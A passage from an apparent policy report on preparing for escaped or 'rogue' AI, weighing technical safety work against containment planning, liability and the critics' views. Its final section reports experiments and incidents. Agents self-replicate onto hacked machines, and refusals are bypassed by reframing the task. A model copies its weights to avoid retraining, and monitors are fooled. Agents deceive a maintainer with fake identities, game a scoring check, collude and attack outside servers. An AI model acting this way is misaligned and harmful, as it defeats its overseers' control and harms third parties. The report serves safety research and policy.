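Some measures would divert effort from technical safety work, but others would not. Gruetzemacher expects circuit breakers to be politically easy, but calls preparations for the more severe steps against a hostile AI "politically expensive". Hardening the world against a superintelligence would also take a lot of money and many experts, and even efforts to build food reserves have made little progress.

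A government could also choose the politically easy option of publishing an emergency plan, announce that it had dealt with rogue AI, and put off difficult decisions about testing or limits on companies. The plan would then have displaced technical safety work even if it cost almost nothing. Such displacement would be hard to prove, but officials can make it less likely by treating response plans and safety requirements as separate commitments.

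### An illustrative model of the choice

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when a given amount of effort would do more good in technical work than in preparation:

Expected loss ∝ p × [s + (1 − s) × q]

Here p is the chance of a serious escape, s is the share of escapes that nothing could contain, and q is the chance that people fail to contain an escape that could be contained. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the model, every uncontained escape does the same damage and a contained one does none.

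Suppose p is 10% and q is 50%. With the same money, technical work could cut p to 9%, or preparation could cut q to 40%. The table shows the resulting chance of an uncontained escape.

| Share nothing could contain (s) | Neither | Technical work | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 1/3 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2/3 | 8.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

Technical work always cuts the loss by 10%, because it prevents escapes of both kinds equally. Preparation cuts it by 20% if people have a chance of containing every escape, but by less as s rises:

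Reduction from preparation = 20% × (1 − s) / (1 + s)

The two are equal when s is one-third, and technical work is better when s is higher. Someone who worries mainly about escaped copies of roughly human ability should therefore put more into preparation than someone who worries mainly about superintelligence, which may be impossible to contain.

The result also depends on what each kind of work costs. If preparation were cheaper, so that the same money could reduce q to 0.3, it would be the better choice until s reached 60%. Costs that low are plausible for the first hotline or drill, because so little preparation has been done, but less plausible for the tenth. It probably makes sense to fund the cheap parts of preparation first and then compare it with technical work again.

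Doing both preparation and technical safety work is better than doing either alone. At s = 0, the two together would reduce the chance of an uncontained escape to 3.6%. Preparation prevents slightly less damage when technical work is also done, because there are fewer escapes to contain.

Developers don't have to adopt each other's alignment work, so a 10% cut in p is harder to achieve than it sounds. If one company accounts for a quarter of the risk of an escape, and only that company uses a new alignment method, the method has to cut the company's own risk by 40% to cut the total by 10%. A published method would cut the total much more if every developer adopted it, but the least careful developers may be the last to do so.

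It also matters which escapes technical work prevents. Suppose the most capable systems could still get around it, so that it prevented only escapes that people might have contained anyway. At s = 1/3, cutting p to 9% would then reduce the chance of an uncontained escape only to about 6.2%, and preparation would reduce it more. If technical work mainly stopped the worst escapes, it would do better than the table shows.

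The model leaves out the harm from contained escapes and from containment itself, which makes preparation look better than it might be. It also leaves out preparation's usefulness against cyberattacks, pandemics and careless developers, which makes preparation look worse. Timing is missing too. A hotline might be ready within months, while alignment research may take years to become useful but stay useful for decades. Because s will probably rise as AI becomes more capable, a budget that makes sense now could be wrong in two years.

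Nobody knows the real values, but two people who disagree about the budget can still use the model to check whether their disagreement comes from different views about s, the cost of the work, or how AI companies would respond to the extra protection.

### Moral hazard

In the model at s = 0, preparation reduces the chance of an uncontained escape from 5% to 4%. If companies then took bigger risks and the chance of an escape, p, rose by 25%, from 10% to 12.5%, the benefit would disappear, since 12.5% × 0.4 is 5%. At s = 1/3, an increase in p of about 11% would cancel it.

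Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* explains why people might respond this way. People often take more risks with something once it becomes safer, which can cancel some or all of the improvement, or even make the overall risk higher than before. A 1975 study concluded that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and the evidence for the effect is apparently especially strong in NASCAR racing.

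Trammell's model has one AI company, which decides how capable to make its system. C is the system's capability, S is the amount of safety work that other people have done, and k is how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the company tries to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

It does this by choosing C = S − k, or by building nothing if S is less than k. The table shows what happens when k is 1.

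| Safety work (S) | Capability the company chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

With little safety work, the company finds AI too dangerous to build. More safety work makes building it worthwhile, and with each additional improvement the company goes further than the improvement justifies from everyone else's point of view. If the company thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe, k would be 0 and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work makes people safer in this version only if the company considers life without AI even worse than a catastrophe.

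Good containment and technical safety work would both count as safety work here, since both make a given level of capability less likely to end in disaster. Trammell's own example is a technical one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It makes AI more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous models. In the allocation model, an 11% rise in p would cancel the benefit of technical work, compared with 25% for preparation at s = 0. Moral hazard is therefore a poor reason to choose technical work over preparation unless companies respond more strongly to preparation.

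It would be surprising if preparations such as a government hotline or a stock of medicine led AI companies to do less technical safety work. A company notices when a technical method makes its product more reliable, and it can sell the improvement. A hotline or a stock of medicine does nothing for the product, and the company may barely know about it. Promises of rescue would be more dangerous, for instance if a government suggested that it could shut down any AI within an hour.

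The worst results in Trammell's model also depend on the company's benefits from greater capability growing without limit. If the benefits level off, safety work can make things worse at first and better later. In Trammell's example, if aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes. Once many people were flying, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly. AI companies still seem to expect a lot from each increase in capability, so they may be nearer the early stage, where safety work can make things worse, than the later one.

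Limits on capability would also weaken the effect. If a regulator held C at 1 in Trammell's model, increasing S from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%, instead of lowering it to 47%. This is a good reason to combine preparation with safety requirements or an agreement to slow down. It would also help to tell people when a safety measure has achieved less than they think, as a commenter on Trammell's essay suggested. A government could do this by publishing the results of drills that went badly.

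Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. There is little basis for saying whether preparation would raise the risk of an escape by 25%.

### Who pays when a company's AI fails

In the Hugging Face breach, one company's failure harmed another. Common Dreams quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration and saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company". Delangue has a point, but companies can share responsibility for safety without all bearing the consequences of one company's mistake.

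A company that doesn't pay for all the damage it causes will usually spend too little on preventing it. Suppose safer testing would cost $10 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The testing would prevent $20 million of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But if the company would have to pay for only 30% of the damage, it would save only $6 million, so it might skip the testing.

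Public preparation could make this worse. If emergency planning reduced the damage from an accident to $600 million, safer testing would prevent $12 million of damage on average, so the testing would still be worth its cost. But the company's own saving would fall to $3.6 million. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would buy the safer testing with or without the emergency plan. The problem is therefore mainly that the company doesn't pay for all the damage, not the government's preparation.

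Heath thinks OpenAI's use of the word "resilience" implies that the company is comfortable presenting AI's progress as "inevitable and something to be withstood". Zaremba told Heath, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." In his essay, Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". Heath doesn't accuse OpenAI of shifting the burden to the public, but the public might end up bearing it if society has to withstand whatever AI companies build.

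The comparison with fire is also misleading because OpenAI designs its models, choosing how to train them and when to release them. Zaremba's examples of resilience include building codes and electrical standards as well as fire departments. The public usually pays for the fire department, but codes and standards make builders and manufacturers pay to prevent fires. A fair version of resilience to AI would include both publicly funded emergency response and rules that make AI developers pay for prevention.

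Some evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI simply wants to pass on its costs. Its foundation is paying for resilience, although voluntarily and with control over what it funds. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) also commits OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Such requirements could make companies spend more on prevention but wouldn't necessarily make them compensate anyone after a failure.

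Governments may find it difficult to make them pay. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts weren't very optimistic about any of them, and grew more doubtful during the study that most were feasible. They rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They answered in January and February 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach, so they might be more optimistic now.

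A levy on the companies that train the most capable models could pay for hotlines, inspectors and drills without taking money from alignment research. The levy would give companies an extra reason to be careful only if it rose with the risk, and regulators would need much better ways to measure that risk than they have now.

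## The objection that rogue AI is the wrong threat to prepare for

Some critics think "rogue AI" is a misleading name for a company's negligence, so most of the solution is to hold AI companies accountable for their failures. Others accept that AI could do enormous harm, but expect the harm to come from how people use it or from people slowly losing influence, with no escaped system to stop.

### Negligence under another name

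The October 2026 article on the "War Games" problem argues that only humans go rogue, so the developer is to blame when an agent breaks into a server. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that works in headlines but hides important issues.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They think extra investment would probably do more good in *AI control* (safeguards outside the AI system, such as limits on its access) than in alignment. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

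Making companies bear the cost of poor safety has worked before. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes how American meatpackers, steamboat operators and garment makers competed by skimping on safety until regulation made this expensive. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies have faced less pressure, because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm.

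Harm from AI agents might be hard to trace too. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. A less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. In the earlier example, a company would spend $10 million on safer testing only if it expected to pay for at least half the damage from an accident. If it thinks victims have less than a 50% chance of tracing the harm to its agents, it will skip the testing even if the law makes it fully liable.

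Some agents may have no owner to sue. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expects many to act with no one controlling them or accountable for them. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he explains that shutting off a rogue agent would require tracing the harm to it, finding its hardware and whoever is responsible, and being able to force a shutdown. A court would also need the first two, so better tracing would help with both liability and containment.

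But liability doesn't stop an agent that is already loose. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program spread much too fast, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris considered releasing a second program to neutralise the first but didn't, and system administrators who mostly didn't know each other worked through the night to stop it.

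Someone can reject the word "rogue" entirely and still want much of the preparation. Somebody had to stop the Morris worm, and that didn't require believing it had a will of its own. A Cornell commission found that its author, Morris, had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. The Foundation for American Innovation treats the Hugging Face breach as a similar "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems produce even under flawless management. It recommends building groups that can respond quickly to such accidents, instead of banning kinds of experiment.

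In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a more philosophical version of the objection. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice and question an instruction that had become absurd. Language models, they say, cannot do this. They are "plot extenders", which continue a story along the lines set by earlier text. Archer and Suhendra conclude that an AI that ruins the world to carry out a harmless request is a contradiction, because it would be general enough to overpower humanity but not general enough to see that its plan made no sense.

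Their own example, a chess engine, can beat any human without registering that a game is pointless, which suggests a reply. The contradiction holds only if escaping human control requires the kind of reflection that models lack, and agents have already broken into other companies' servers without it. If an agent can't tell when its task has become absurd, that also seems like a good reason to have a way of stopping it.

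The critics are right about blame, and "rogue" is a poor word if it makes people forget who built the system. But this report defines a rogue system by whether anyone controls it, not by whether it has rebelled, so the same preparation can continue under another name.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree more broadly with people who fear superintelligence. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform the world, but over decades, and that people can remain in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

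They expect the change to be slow because a new AI method has little economic effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If this pattern continues, people will have more time to set limits before AI runs much critical infrastructure.

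Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They would focus on keeping power from AI, whereas people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough AI will get power, and so focus on its goals. Auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and narrow permissions can all help limit that power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

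They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters a lot for containment because, if it is right, the safeguard described earlier of requiring five officials to approve an action is a strong one. Experiments that measure whether people come to believe a claim don't settle whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests, since participants usually lose nothing by changing their minds.

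#### Why they prefer general resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it had been told to get them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system might instead behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise, but they see such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

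By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the word describes how people might settle the question, not how big the risk is. Anyone who had to plan before those measurements would have been right to take the 2% seriously. It is also much harder to measure what a future AI will do than where an asteroid is going.

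They also object to deciding policy by multiplying probabilities by damage, because there is no useful set of past AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. This is a fair criticism of the earlier shutdown calculation, which used an invented 40% chance of a real threat. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, and much preparation for rogue AI meets that standard.

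| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If an AI escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Shows how AI fails in practice | Reveals the escape sooner |
| Narrow permissions and circuit breakers | Prevents accidents | Limits what the AI can reach |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Protects them from criminals | Protects them from the AI too |
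| More technical expertise in government | Improves regulation | Speeds up the response |
| Open-weight models and many competing developers | Spreads power and defensive tools | Makes dangerous systems harder to find and stop |
| Limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI | Concentrates power and creates a single point of failure | Leaves fewer systems to watch |

Both sides can support the first four measures. They disagree about the last two because Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about people using AI for their own ends, and think the best defence is to prevent any group from holding too much power. Defending against superintelligence might instead require a few authorities to control the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open models only cautiously for now, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

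#### How the predictions have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) notes average economic growth in the United States, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. But they also point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An escaped agent doesn't have to wait either, so slow adoption offers little protection against one that can hack.

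Their predictions about control have been less accurate. In 2025, they predicted that people would keep AI under control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. In September 2026, they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, when, on their argument, people should be able to catch badly behaved systems safely. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They used to think that AI tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, but now think AI agents could plausibly change that.

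The evidence on AI research is less clear. An August 2026 study listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* found early evidence, from two cases, that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. A few weeks earlier, employees of the leading companies had warned that such research might soon be automated.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the 2026 incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the public learned about misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But those tracks weren't obvious to everyone. *A big week for AI denialism*, published by Platformer, reports that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days. 80,000 Hours regards the same incidents as warning shots, and thinks that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

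Both readings fit the evidence. Small, visible failures are reassuring only if people fix the cause before the agents improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether companies will. Their essays are more convincing about which measures to take first than about how small the danger is.

### Catastrophe without a rogue AI

Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* complains that AI policy debates in Washington have become arguments about godlike machines. One side wants to slow their development before they kill everyone, while the other wants to build them sooner. Some researchers worry about catastrophes that don't involve a godlike machine.

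#### Polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers a fairly undramatic future in which many governments and companies share power, people can keep up with events, and no AI wants to seize the world's resources. AI could still bring a "polycrisis", a cluster of harms that make one another worse. These might include cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and growing inequality. Bales argues that together they could do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, possibly enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

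The main reason is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Suppose a country can handle ten serious emergencies a year, and AI-enabled cyberattacks, accidents and political violence each cause six. It could cope with any one of these alone, but together they cause 18, so eight go unhandled. If the violence also reduces the country's capacity to seven, then 11 go unhandled.

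Bales describes several ways AI could reduce this capacity. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Rich people with private healthcare and gated communities may see little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

The crisis could then become permanent in three ways. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power. Competing groups could hand most important decisions to AI. Or an AI could take over a society too divided and overstretched to resist. The last possibility means polycrisis isn't simply an alternative to rogue AI. Bales thinks a takeover that would fail today might succeed during a polycrisis.

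Bales deliberately looks at how things could go wrong and sets aside ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber defence. The argument shows that polycrisis deserves study, which is all Bales claims, but it provides little evidence about how likely a polycrisis is.

#### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI is hostile and no single advance is transformative. Companies and governments have good reasons to give more work to AI as it becomes cheaper and better, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. Institutions then need people less. For example, a government that raised most of its taxes from automated companies would have less reason to look after workers.

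Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked, but the owner may have set a crude target, such as economic growth. Bales adds that people who noticed the problem might struggle to reverse it. The most powerful might be benefiting, anyone who stopped using AI while others continued could be outcompeted, and many people would have lost the skills to take over the AIs' work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because a society with failing institutions might also fail to keep building chips and data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor take the slower harms of AI very seriously but doubt that these harms threaten humanity's existence.

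#### Why an emergency plan would miss both

A plan for a sudden escape begins with an alarm and ends when people have removed the escaped system, but neither the beginning nor the end fits these threats well.

| Step | Sudden escape | Polycrisis | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | An unauthorised transfer or attack | Many alarms, each of which seems manageable | No alarm, because people approved every change |
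| **Containment** | Disconnect the machines | No single system to disconnect | Disconnection stops services that people depend on |
| **Threat neutralisation** | Erase the copies | Repair institutions and public trust | Return decisions to people, who may need retraining |

Gradual change is a particular problem for emergency thresholds. Suppose a government would declare an emergency if the share of important decisions made by people fell by 10% in a year. If the share fell by 3% every year, the government would never declare one, even though after 30 years the share would be only 40% of what it was. A threshold based on the total loss would work better, but it might be hard to agree on how to measure that loss.

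The objection is therefore right about plans to find and delete escaped copies, but not about all coordination infrastructure. Companies that are afraid to stop delegating work to AI because their competitors won't stop face much the same dilemma as developers who are afraid to slow down. Both groups could use agreements that each side can check. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and more research. Drills could help too, since a hospital that practised working without its AI systems for a day would learn how dependent on them it had become and be readier for a shutdown.

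### Abuse of emergency powers

Bales suggests that efforts to prevent a polycrisis should focus on stopping power from becoming too concentrated. Some preparations for rogue AI could concentrate power further. A government that can disconnect networks to stop an AI can also disconnect them during a protest, and if it monitors large computers for escaped agents, it can learn what its political opponents and their companies are doing.

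In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer three tests for whether a measure is "extraordinary" and so needs a stronger justification: whether it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but haven't seen, whether it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. A hotline does none of these things. Compulsory monitoring of computing power would probably do the first two, even if a legislature approved it. An emergency order to disconnect a cloud region could do all three, since hospitals and shops would lose service because of an attack that might never come.

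Governments have overreached before when a technology frightened them. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, investigated a programmer for releasing some, and proposed that every such product include a way for officials to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Other powers have lasted, including the FBI's surveillance, which expanded partly because terrorists used dynamite.

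The essay warns that controls on AI could keep growing. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known and adversaries can match the leading models within months. A government would therefore need ever stricter rules to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. This argument is stronger against permanent limits on who may have AI than against containing an escaped system. A copy of a leading model still needs many chips to run, so officials could disconnect particular machines without controlling what everyone publishes.

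Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who want extraordinary powers to specify the limits of those powers in advance, and they favour spreading authority among several regulators. A shutdown law could follow this advice by naming who may give the order and which systems it covers, and by making the order lapse after three days unless a court renews it. One office could then act quickly while sharing authority with the court. Monitors of computing power could report only whether somebody had exceeded a limit, as the confidential monitor does in the example of two developers agreeing to slow down.

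If such a law used "rogue" as newspapers sometimes do, for any agent that goes beyond its task, officials could shut down almost any company that used AI. A narrower law would require evidence that nobody controlled the system and that it could cause serious harm.

These safeguards might fail under a government that ignored its courts. But a government without a shutdown law would still face pressure to act in an emergency, and might use whatever powers it could find. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later.

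## Whether AI agents already act and spread without instruction

People who want to prepare for rogue AI and people who think it is the wrong threat often cite the same experiments and incidents. Most of these are evidence of AI agents' ability to act or spread without instruction, their inclination to do so, or harm from it, but not of all three.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

The clearest evidence that AI agents can spread comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade put an agent on one computer and told it to break into a second one, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy running. Palisade counted a run as a success only if the copy could answer questions.

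Palisade instructed the agents in the prompt to replicate and named the machine to attack. The targets were also weak. Each ran a web application that the researchers had built with one simple flaw and no added defences. The application also held a password for the whole machine, which is rare in real applications.

| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
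|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

These models copied Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, rather than themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private. Qwen models did copy themselves, though less reliably. The large version of Qwen3.5 succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model that needs only one chip, succeeded in 33%.

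If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15%. But refusals do not reliably prevent attacks. The Qwen models often refused to attack a machine without authorisation, and Palisade could get around this by describing the job as a hacking contest or a safety test.

The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, a single instruction led Qwen3.6-27B to spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. In a larger set of runs, the large Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

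Even a 6% success rate could let a population of copies grow if they kept trying to replicate. Replication takes up to an hour, and Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would produce about 14 more. That calculation assumes an unlimited supply of poorly protected machines with the right chips, and few machines on the internet have those chips. Palisade thinks finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle, and it did not test whether agents could find them.

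The experiment therefore shows that agents can replicate onto weak targets when told to, and that this ability improved very quickly. Newer models have since replaced all six in the table, so the best models could probably now exceed 81% against the same targets.

There is much less evidence that agents replicate on their own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reported no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, although its measure of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

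### What METR found inside four AI companies

Before the summer of 2026, the best evidence on whether AI agents were inclined to act without instruction came from METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR judged that small rogue deployments were plausible inside four AI companies. It based this judgment on benchmarks, records of past incidents, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

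METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a rogue deployment would need to last. METR judged that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

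When agents deceived people or exceeded their limits, they did so to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR also tested whether a company would notice a misbehaving model. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and companies can read it, so the same sabotage would be much harder for a model. This protection would weaken if future models could plan without writing anything down.

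### Unauthorised actions in a British test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving a machine running a hacking test. In the test, AI agents were supposed to find protected information on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions targeting real people or organisations on the live internet.

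| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

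This is evidence that the agent was inclined to deceive people, because nobody had told it to. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. The agent didn't escape, since AISI itself had connected it to the internet.

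The 21% figure for Mythos 5 may be misleading. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, which left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. The nine runs therefore don't represent nine independent decisions to break the rules. AISI also doesn't know when the agent realized it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of the exercise.

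Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its bounds. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts do not explain every case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

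The break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month was much larger. It happened during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

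#### Why the agents did it

The incident began with tasks that agents could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solvable one. One agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting.

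The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a second check of their records would disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the check worked.

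METR had an AI system classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scoring, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. When METR read the records itself, it also found agents that risked failing their tasks to get information for the group, sometimes after others had pressed them to "sacrifice" themselves.

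Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a compromised account. But in about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

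About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised to deceive the scoring program, although METR saw only small trials of the technique. METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. This finding is less certain than the others because METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material.

#### Before and after the attack

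METR's investigation covered one week, and OpenAI's report shows that the behaviour started much earlier and ended later.

- **8 to 13 May:** During training, agents that could not reach files they needed began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
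- **5 and 6 July:** After heavy use by agents made the store crash, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it, and replaced it.
- **8 July:** A day after testing resumed, agents built a new message board by a different method.
- **19 July:** Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own computers. Separately, agents running on another internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the store.

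The harm was limited. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

The July events fit METR's judgment from the spring fairly well. OpenAI failed to notice the attack at the time, mostly because nobody was looking closely. Once staff investigated the 19 July alert, they took only hours to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and their determined effort ended the agents' access.

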